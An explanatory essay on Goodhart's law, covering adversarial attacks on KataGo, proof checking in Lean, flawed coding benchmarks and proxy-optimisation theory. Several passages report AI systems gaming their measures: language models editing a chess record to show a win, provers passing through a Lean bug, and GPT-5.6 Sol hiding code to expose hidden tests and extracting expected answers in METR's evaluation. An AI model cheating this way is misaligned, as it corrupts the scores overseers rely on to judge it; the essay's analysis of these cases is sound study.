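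Many Go players would say that KataGo had really won. Wang and colleagues answer that its settings specified these rules, that it had trained on them and that they had switched off its options for human-style scoring. Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, regard the premature pass as a programmer's oversight that was easy to fix. The fix was easy, and when Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. But the original loss may have been genuine even if a simple bug caused it, because a scoring rule, though as arbitrary as the length of a 100-metre sprint, determines who wins once the players have agreed on it.

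A new adversary, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, uses a strategy unrelated to scoring rules. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late, and the adversary captures all of it. Losing that many stones loses the game under any normal version of the rules.

This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (roughly, search simulations) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and coauthor, learned the attack from the game records and used it himself to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

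The adversary that beats KataGo plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. Its win rate against KataGo defines how well it does against KataGo, but is almost no evidence of how well it plays in general.

### Attempts to defend it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The original adversary soon rarely won, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

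In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network KataGo used. New cyclic attacks beat all three defences, as the table shows.

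| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022 (Wang and colleagues) | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022 (Wang and colleagues) | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on cyclic positions (Tseng and colleagues) | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence (Tseng and colleagues) | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer (Tseng and colleagues) | 65,536 | 78% |

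Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture. The adversary using this attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at a modest 512 visits, but it did worse against deeper search.

The defences partly worked. Against the version hardened by nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Training against a known attack also took little compute. But KataGo learned to handle the particular rings it had seen and remained vulnerable to slightly different ones, which a human novice can deal with after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own blind spots may never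 reach the positions that would expose them.

Ordinary opponents still find KataGo extremely hard to beat. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Go Magic, 2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with it on even terms, so Shin, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time when he played it in 2026. He won two of the three games.

### The estimate and the win

One could read the KataGo losses as a case of a constitutive measure failing under Goodhart's law, because a program optimised for winning lost to an opponent that any club player can beat.

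The win condition correctly counted KataGo's losses as losses, but KataGo's estimate of its chances was wrong. Wang and colleagues found that in the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring. That estimate is an evidential proxy for winning. KataGo picks moves that score well on it, and the adversary steers the game towards positions where the estimate is badly wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial Goodhart.

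KataGo's search also gives some weight to the expected score, so KataGo is not a pure example of training on wins. The score term can't explain the weakness, however, because Leela Zero learns from wins and losses alone and Pelrine beat it with the same attack.

The errors also appear when no one is looking for them. Haque and colleagues tested KataGo on Go endgames simple enough for a mathematical method to solve exactly. In 120 positions that White can always win by half a point, the exact solver won every game as White, while KataGo, with a small search, lost 11. In one position with a single winning move, KataGo missed that move even after examining 200,000 positions, and it estimated its chance of winning at 30–34% when the true figure was 100%. The researchers found similar but rarer mistakes by Leela Chess Zero in chess endings with only four or five pieces, where complete databases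 of perfect play exist.

More search usually helps because it replaces estimates with the consequences of actual moves, although Haque and colleagues found chess positions in which extra search led to a worse move. In the table above, the attacker's share of wins against the 2022 version falls from 97% to 72% as the number of visits rises. KataGo's play is therefore roughly Goodhart-free in the weak sense, since more optimisation tends to bring more wins. It is far from Goodhart-free in the strict sense, because a loss after a 99% estimate is a very large shortfall.

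### Does AlphaZero optimise winning?

AI researchers disagree about whether a system like AlphaZero optimises the reward (the +1 for a win) or only things that correlated with reward during training.

Those who think a Go or chess program optimises only correlates of winning point out that the reward shapes the network during training but mostly plays no direct part when the program chooses a move. In the middle of a game, the search hardly ever reaches a final result, so it compares values that the network has learned. These could reflect anything that accompanied winning during training, such as capturing pieces or a pattern no human has named. If most of the program's skill comes from those values, then the program optimises them.

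Their opponents reply that the search is primary and the network only stores the results of earlier searches to save time. With enough simulations, tree search converges on the full game tree, where every line ends in a real win, draw or loss and errors in the network no longer matter. AlphaZero will give up pieces in chess, or territory in Go, whenever search finds that doing so makes a win more likely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its goal is pieces or territory. Further training and search correct its value estimates where they are wrong.

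The second side is right about where the process leads in the limit, and the effect of extra search on KataGo fits its prediction. But KataGo still lost 72% of games at ten million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer, and nobody can run enough search to remove every error. The identity argument guarantees strict freedom from Goodhart effects only for an optimiser that ranks its options by the win itself, whereas real programs rank nearly all of their options by an estimate of it. AlphaZero's estimates are unusually good because millions of actual results have corrected them, but that is a weaker guarantee than identity.

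### A boat race and an altered game

KataGo's designers at least gave the program the right goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that was given the wrong one when it was trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The program instead learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly as they reappeared, and never finished.

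Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) treats the score as a proxy for winning. The score easily fails the description test, since the circling boat gets a top score without finishing the race. The score would be constitutive for a player who cared only about points, and the boat did very well for such a player.

DeepMind (2020) explains the failure in terms of reward shaping, the practice of giving a learner small rewards on the way to a goal. Some shaping rewards are harmless. Suppose every position on the course has a number for how far along it is, and the reward for each move is the new number minus the old one. If later rewards aren't discounted, the rewards for a boat that circles back to where it started add up to zero. In CoastRunners, however, the boat could score from the same targets each time it circled. A chess program rewarded for each capture would have a similar incentive to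 delay checkmate while there were still pawns to take.

Language models told to win at chess have sometimes altered the recorded position instead of outplaying their opponent. The file then showed a winning position that nobody had reached by legal moves, so the recorded result did not match the defined goal. On Suits's account of cheating, there was no win at all. AlphaZero could not alter the record because it could only choose among legal moves, and separate code worked out the result. In every situation it could reach, that code recorded a win if and only if there was a win under the rules. This match depended on keeping the record out of the program's reach, and the definition of checkmate does not ensure that.

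## Checked proofs and passing tests

A computer can check a mathematical proof or test a piece of software, much as it can work out who has won a game of chess. AI developers use both checks to train and grade their models, and each ends in a pass or a fail. If a proof passes and the checker works, the theorem follows from the axioms, but software that passes its tests may still be wrong.

### How a proof assistant accepts a proof

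A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Lean is one of the most widely used. Checking a theorem in Lean takes three steps.

1. Someone translates the theorem into Lean's language. This formal statement fixes the exact meaning of every term, such as whether "number" means a natural number or a real one.
2. A person or an AI model writes a proof. Authors rarely spell out every inference. They call on tactics, which are small programs that search for the missing steps and build a complete formal proof.
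3. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, goes through the complete proof and checks each step against a fixed set of rules. If one step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

The tactics can safely be complicated and unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. It doesn't matter whether the proof came from a great mathematician or a language model that tried ten thousand guesses. Only the kernel has to be right, and it is small enough for experts to examine closely.

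### A pass that guarantees the goal

If the kernel is sound, it accepts a proof only when the statement is derivable from Lean's axioms. That does not make acceptance the definition of mathematical truth. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. Either the statement or its negation is true in each case, so some truths have no proof from those axioms. (Some philosophers of mathematics do hold that truth consists in provability, but they don't usually mean provability in one particular program.)

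If the axioms are true, the kernel's acceptance of a proof entails that the theorem is true, because the rules of inference preserve truth. Acceptance is therefore more than a correlate of truth. Let M be 1 if the kernel accepts a proof and 0 if it doesn't, and let G be 1 if the theorem is true and 0 if it is false. M − G can be 0, or −1 when the kernel rejects a proof of a true theorem, but it can never be +1. Optimisation does harm by finding options whose score exceeds their worth, and here there are none.

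Searching for accepted proofs is therefore Goodhart-free in the strict sense, as long as the goal is for the theorem to be true. But acceptance doesn't define truth, or even coincide with it, because true statements that lack a proof are never accepted. This is a counterexample to the idea that every escape from Goodhart's law involves a measure that defines the goal.

A defender of that idea could reply that a definition is still involved at an earlier step, because Lean's rules define what counts as a derivation. They do, but most people want derivations in order to learn what is true. Getting from a derivation to a truth depends on an argument that the rules preserve truth, not on a definition.

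An accepted proof entails that its theorem is true, but the number of accepted proofs can rise while the number of true theorems published falls. Suppose a mathematician publishes ten true theorems a year and formalises two of them. Her university starts paying for formalised theorems, so she spends more time on Lean and publishes only six theorems a year, all formalised. Her accepted proofs rise from two to six, while her true theorems fall from ten to six. The number of accepted proofs never exceeded the number of true theorems she published, but optimising for it still reduced her output.

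### Getting past the kernel

The guarantee holds only if the kernel has checked the proof, and some AI provers' proofs have been accepted without that check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five benchmarks, sets of formal problems that developers use to compare provers. It describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one tactic report success although the kernel had never checked a finished proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose developers trained it by rewarding accepted proofs, depended on this bug.

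Other loopholes are easier to close. A prover can cite an axiom that someone left in the problem file, including one that asserts the answer. It can also use a shortcut that makes Lean accept the output of compiled code without checking it. Compiler bugs have allowed people to "prove" a contradiction that way, from which any statement follows. Lean's community has released a stricter checker, comparator, which allows only a conservative list of axioms and forbids the shortcut. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend such strictness but point out that comparator would not have caught the earlier bug.

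In all these cases, the recorded result is "accepted" even though the theorem may not be derivable. The same problem arises when a language model edits the file of a chess game.

### When the formal statement means something else

Even a perfect kernel certifies only the formal statement. Take the claim that subtracting 5 from a whole number never gives a negative result. It is false, since 2 − 5 = −3. But Lean accepts this:

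```
theorem never_negative (n : ℕ) : n - 5 ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le (n - 5)
```

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. The symbol ℕ makes n a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, and 2 − 5 is 0. The proof only has to cite the fact that no natural number is less than 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the formal statement is true, but a reader would take the statement for a different claim.

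A contradictory assumption does even more harm. Suppose a problem concerns the smallest period of a repeating sequence, and the translator writes "no number smaller than N is a period". Every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0 places, so the assumption is impossible for any positive N. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover can complete the proof in a line or two without solving the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in an early version of CombiBench, one of the benchmarks they audited.

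It has also happened with an open problem. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved the formal version of problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Anyone who runs a prover over hundreds of open problems should expect some of the accepted proofs to be of mistranslated statements. Some mistranslations make a problem impossible, but others make it easy, and the prover will solve the easy ones early. Selecting for accepted proofs therefore also selects for translation errors that make problems easier. The formal statement is only evidence of what the informal theorem means, so Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to any other proxy.

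### How often translations go wrong

Published error rates measure different things. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems, of the 488 in the miniF2F mathematics benchmark, that no prover could solve as formalised. This rate of about 3% excludes problems whose formal version was merely easier than the original.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of their five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. They found 398 defects where a computer could certify that the statement was impossible to prove or empty. The versions overlap, and a single benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the defects, so these figures don't amount to a 4% error rate. The largest benchmark, FormalMath, had 141 defects in 5,560 problems. The count also excludes subtler errors of meaning, such as a missing condition in a statement that can still be proved.

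AI models now do much of the translating. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) reports that the share of their translations that Lean accepts as well-formed rose from about 53% to about 76% in two years. *Safe* (2025), which translated individual steps of reasoning instead of whole theorems, produced valid Lean for 72.2% of 43,652 steps. But well-formed means only that Lean can read the statement, and the subtraction example above is also well-formed.

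Deciding whether a translation keeps the meaning requires judgement, and judges disagree. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, the choice of automatic judge could change the measured share of faithful translations by 25 percentage points or more. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models as judges on 92 problems whose errors they had established from community reports and corrected versions. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of the errors it reported were real.

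Formalisation still helps a great deal, because it reduces what people have to check. A proof can run to thousands of lines, while the statement and the definitions behind it are usually far shorter.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. An earlier release, which OpenAI described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included a Lean certificate for every result.

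The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected or clarified fourteen more. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a kernel checking the same argument line by line would have stopped at the error because the next line would not have followed.

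Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones. He worries that more than half have no Lean verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts related to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

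A manuscript without a formal proof may be correct, but its readers have to rely on ordinary evidence, such as the model's record and the opinion of experts who have worked through the argument. That evidence is weaker here than for a single paper, because choosing the most convincing of several thousand attempts favours mistakes that are hard to spot as well as correct proofs.

A Lean proof doesn't make a theorem new or interesting either. A prover could produce endless true sums, and the kernel would accept every one. Part of the purpose of mathematical research is understanding, and Sutherland's colleagues have had trouble understanding the texts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop".

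### A right theorem with a different proof

A month before that release, OpenAI had announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. It published a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they did not match. In one lemma, for example, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker.

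They give a school-level example of how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the formal proof was valid, but the proof the model had supposedly translated was still wrong.

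Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the entailment holds for the theorem but doesn't extend to the written paper, whose lemmas other mathematicians may want to reuse.

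They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a few specialists from agreeing on what one particular theorem means.

### What a software test shows

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A program that sorts lists might pass a thousand such tests and still fail on an empty list if none of the tests used one. Tests sample a program's behaviour, so passing them is evidence that the program works, and more varied tests give better evidence.

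A failed test should be more informative than a passed one. In an ideal test suite, every test checks only what the task requires, so a correct program passes them all and a single failure proves that the program is wrong. Passing every test would still not prove the program correct. A proof checker is the reverse, because its kernel's acceptance is conclusive but its rejection leaves open whether the theorem is true. Real test suites often fall short of the ideal, and they can both reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones.

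### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects. A model reads the description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests from the original project. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They judged about 82 of these (59.4%), or a sixth of the benchmark, to be seriously flawed.

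In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of the original programmer's solution. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things that weren't in the task description. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs together. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so code that correctly fixes only the described bug fails.

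The audit was poorly suited to finding the opposite error, where tests accept wrong code. It looked only at tasks that a model often failed, and such errors would mostly appear among the passes.

Flawed tests also change what a high score indicates. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, presumably because the projects are public and were in its training data. For one task, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A model that has memorized such details can pass tests that a better programmer who hasn't seen them would fail.

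### Tests that accept wrong code

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but then audited that too and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

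Many of the faults were again tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out what the tests required. But this audit also found tests that checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents identified this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers found it in 9.4%. The gap suggests that such faults are harder to agree on. Reviewers can directly examine a correct solution that fails, but to spot a missing test they have to work out what should have been covered.

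Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete fixes that still passed the tests, or guessed or remembered what an unfair test required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied the answers from the projects' version history.

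### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

Cheating can change a score enormously. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In some tasks it hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

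| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

The rows differ only in how the same model behaviour is scored, which changes the estimate by a factor of more than twenty. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust.

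Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible of the three options if the aim is to measure programming skill, but the resulting figure of 11.3 hours could still be wrong. It may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, or too high, because METR may have missed some of the cheating.

When a model passes one of METR's tests by stealing the answer, METR rejects the pass, so by the correction test the score is a proxy for skill.

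### Defining delivery as a passing score

OpenAI observes that programmers wrote the tests in these benchmarks to validate a particular change, not to set a general standard for solving the task. A contract can make passing tests the standard. Suppose a hospital orders a payroll program, and the contract defines delivery as passing 400 listed tests, just as the rules of chess define winning as checkmate. Each test gives an employee's hours and grade and the correct pay. Both sides then know exactly when payment is due without having to argue about quality.

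In return for a measure that nobody can dispute, the hospital gives up the right to object that a program doesn't work if it passes the tests. A supplier could store the 400 correct answers in a table and have the program pay everyone else nothing. That program would pass every test, so the supplier would have met the definition of delivery without gaming it, and the hospital would owe the money even though the staff wouldn't get paid.

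Keeping the tests secret would stop the supplier from copying the answers, but then the supplier couldn't tell whether it had met the contract. The hospital could instead require the program to calculate everyone's pay correctly, so that the tests would again be only evidence of this. It could then reject a program that passed all 400 tests but underpaid a nurse, though the two sides might have to argue about what "correctly" means.

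The hospital could also use a formal proof. Programmers can write a specification of what a program should do and prove in a system like Lean that the program meets it for every possible input, not just 400. A table of stored answers could not pass that check, provided the specification covers every employee. The specification plays the same role as the formal statement in mathematics, and it can be wrong in the same ways. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of seL4, a formally verified operating system core whose specification needed many rounds of revision to match how the system was supposed to behave.

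## The nail factory and indicators that are safe to maximise

Accepted proofs are safe to search for because logic ties them to the truth of a theorem. Most measures have no such tie to their goals. In the standard cautionary tale, planners set a Soviet nail factory's target as a number of nails, so it made vast quantities of tiny, useless ones. When they changed the target to total weight, it made a few enormous nails instead.

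The nail factory is a story, and nobody seems to have documented a real one. In 1957 an American news magazine placed it on the Volga, but the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* had already printed a cartoon, apparently in 1954, of a factory that fulfils its plan with one gigantic nail. Some similar cases have better support. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that chandeliers were too heavy because the factories' plans were set in tons.

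The number of nails is not the goal, since a factory could make a million nails too small to hold anything. For some decisions, though, the factory could maximise that number without doing any harm.

### Machines and moulds

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, works through the story in *Constructing Goodhart* with a diagram of causes and effects. The factory's inputs, such as the number of machines and the shape of the mould, affect the number, size and strength of the nails. These three properties together determine the nails' economic value, so an input can affect the value only by changing at least one of them.

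An extra machine makes more nails of the same size and strength, so a manager who goes by the number of nails will correctly rank options that differ in how many machines they use. But a smaller mould makes more nails by making each one smaller, so the number of nails can go up while their total value goes down.

Wentworth's general rule is that a proxy works if it is a bottleneck, meaning that every path from the inputs to the goal runs through it. The goal G is then a function of the proxy M alone, G = f(M), for all the choices in question. The rule also needs f to be always increasing. If radiators affect people's comfort only by changing the temperature, temperature is a bottleneck, but the hottest room is not the most comfortable.

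When f increases, the option with the most nails is also the option with the most value. Doubling the number of nails may less than double the value, but extra nails never reduce it. The number of nails is therefore Goodhart-free in the weak sense for choosing the number of machines, even though it doesn't define the goal.

This argument depends on the diagram being right. If extra machines overstretch the workers, who then let weak nails through, the number of machines also affects strength, and the number of nails is no longer a bottleneck. The argument also depends on what the manager controls. A ministry that chose the mould and the steel, and left the manager to decide only about machines, could safely pay him by the nail. If he could also change the mould, the same payment would give him a reason to make the nails smaller.

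### When the free improvements run out

A path around the proxy makes harm possible but not certain. A mould picked at random would be as likely to be too big as too small, and a factory making giant nails could improve both their number and their size by shrinking the mould. Wentworth argues that real factories rarely start from such a position. Everybody agrees to a change that improves one indicator and harms none, so managers have usually made all those changes already. They then cannot raise any indicator without lowering another, a position economists call Pareto-optimal.

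From there, the factory can only make more nails by making them smaller or weaker. The other indicators get worse immediately, but the value may still rise for a while. A factory full of perfectionists might make too few nails, each far stronger than any carpenter needs, and giving up some strength to make more of them would increase the value. If the push continues, the factory passes the best compromise, and after that the loss in quality from each extra nail outweighs the benefit of having it.

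A reader's comment under the post, refined by Wentworth, gives a two-variable version similar to Neth's example of happiness and beauty. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and resources limit x² + y² to at most 2. Wentworth notes that x looks like a good proxy because of the inside of this circle, where x can grow without reducing y. So the same measure can have an excellent record while resources are left over and begin to do harm once they are fully used.

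### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about this kind of trade-off. In their model, a person wants more of each of several features of the world. A robot can change the world, but the person can describe only some of the features to it, so the robot maximises a proxy that depends on those alone. Resources are limited, increasing any feature uses more of them, and no feature can fall below a certain minimum.

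Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers use those two as the proxy.

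Suppose no feature can go below zero, and the site starts with revenue and quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The system raises revenue and quality equally, first by using up the slack and then by cutting diversity and well-being equally. The total climbs to its maximum of 20, when all four features are at 5. The system keeps going because the proxy can still rise, and it ends with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being at zero, and a total of 14.1.

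Ending with nothing of the omitted features is no accident of these numbers. If the process settles down, every omitted feature must be at its minimum, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose the robot has settled on a state where the proxy is as high as it can go, but diversity, which the proxy omits, is still above its minimum.
2. Lower diversity slightly. The proxy stays the same because it doesn't depend on diversity. Some resources become free because every feature uses them.
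3. Spend those resources on revenue. The proxy goes up.
4. The proxy was therefore not as high as it could go, which contradicts step 1.

The proof doesn't depend on noise or cheating, but it does assume that the robot can move resources from any feature to any other. A manager who controls only the number of machines cannot make more nails by making them weaker or smaller, so the theorem doesn't apply to him.

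The same argument applies even when people don't value the proxy itself. Neth points out that if the goal is x, and someone maximises y because the two have gone together in the past, x falls to its minimum whenever x and y compete for resources. He takes this as one explanation of why correlations disappear under optimisation. For example, a school where good teaching once produced both learning and high marks may raise marks faster by moving hours from teaching to test practice.

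### How bad the end state is

The theorem establishes where the omitted features end up, but that outcome isn't always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal". To guarantee harm, they add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good must include its boundary and be bounded in every direction, so that anyone who keeps changing the world in one way eventually reaches a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. One sufficient condition is, roughly, that each feature adds less and less value relative to the resources it requires as there is more of it.

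Given Compactness, maximising any proxy that omits a feature will eventually push the total value below any given level, provided that the omitted feature can fall low enough. This holds whatever route the robot takes.

Neth's example of happiness (x) and beauty (y), where the value is x + y, shows why that proviso matters. The example satisfies Compactness, but beauty cannot go below zero, so maximising happiness ends at a value of about 4.25. Someone who starts with 3 of each, a value of 6, therefore loses, while someone who starts with 2 of each, a value of 4, gains slightly.

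If beauty could fall to −10, because the world can be positively ugly, the optimiser would give up those ten units for about 0.07 of extra happiness, and the value would end at about −5.7. The two versions have the same proxy and feature costs, and differ only in the minimum. Neth therefore objects that Compactness is too weak, because it doesn't imply that maximising a proxy will make anything worse.

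He also objects that it is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose the value is 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks states as x + y does. A person who starts with 3 of each and maximises happiness still ends up worse off, with the value falling from 0.998 to 0.986. But every state is better than 0, so the set of feasible states at least that good has no lower limit on beauty, and Compactness fails. A condition that is supposed to explain the harm shouldn't fail because someone rescales the values without changing their order.

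### Neth's two conditions

Neth proposes two replacements that don't depend on the scale. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every best attainable state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimums, so under Minimal Balance it cannot lead to a best state. Neth makes the condition plausible by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget. A good bargain would give something to at least one of the people who have no representative at the table.

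Minimal Balance guarantees a loss compared with the best attainable state, but not a reversal. In the happiness example, an optimiser that starts with 2 of happiness and 2 of beauty could move in a straight line to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The value would rise steadily from 4 to 4.25 and never fall.

Actual Balance is stronger and concerns the starting point. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy must then leave things worse than doing nothing. If the start has 3 each of happiness and beauty, Actual Balance holds, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. If it has 2 of each, Actual Balance fails, because the start is worth only 4.

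Whether a real case satisfies Actual Balance depends on what the omitted features contribute. A factory that makes usable nails probably satisfies it, because no quantity of nails that bend when hammered would make up for their weakness. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. At first it gives up a little significance per paper, but then it publishes many versions of the same article, and no number of insignificant papers is worth as much as its earlier research. He thinks most situations are like this, because the world is already "somewhat well-rounded". This presumption is reasonable for institutions that people have adjusted over many years, but weaker for a new one that nobody has tried to improve.

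### A proxy that peaks where the value does

Neth also gives a case in which maximising a proxy does no harm. The value is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, neither feature can go below zero, and the proxy is y. Maximising y drives x to zero, as the theorem implies. But each unit of resources adds 2 to the value when spent on y and only 1 when spent on x, so spending everything on y is best. The proxy and the value both peak at x = 0, y = 5, where the value is 10. Minimal Balance fails here, so the argument against maximising the proxy does not apply.

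Here the value depends on x as well as y, so y doesn't define it. With y held at 2, raising x from 0 to 3 raises the value from 4 to 7. The value and y peak together only because of the rate at which one feature can replace the other.

This agreement is exact when the optimiser uses all its resources. Then x = 5 − y, so the value is (5 − y) + 2y = 5 + y, and each unit added to the proxy adds one unit to the value. Among these options, maximising y is Goodhart-free even in the strict sense. An optimiser that wastes resources is still safe if it reaches the maximum y, but it can lower the value on the way there. For example, moving from x = 5, y = 0 to x = 0, y = 2 raises the proxy from 0 to 2 but lowers the value from 5 to 4.

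Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a way to make a proxy agree with the true value by design. The designer writes a proxy that gives the true value as long as the features it omits don't change, and then prevents the robot from changing them. The proxy then equals the true value in every state the robot can still reach, even though it doesn't define that value. This is difficult in practice because the designer has to hold many features constant, including some that nobody has identified.

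A measure therefore escapes Goodhart's law if it ranks the reachable options in the same order as its goal does, and a definition is one way to ensure this.

### Does the agreement last?

Defenders of definitions can reply that this kind of agreement between a proxy and a goal is fragile, whereas a measure that defines the goal can't diverge from it. A stronger optimiser reaches more options, and sooner or later it will reach some where the proxy and the goal diverge.

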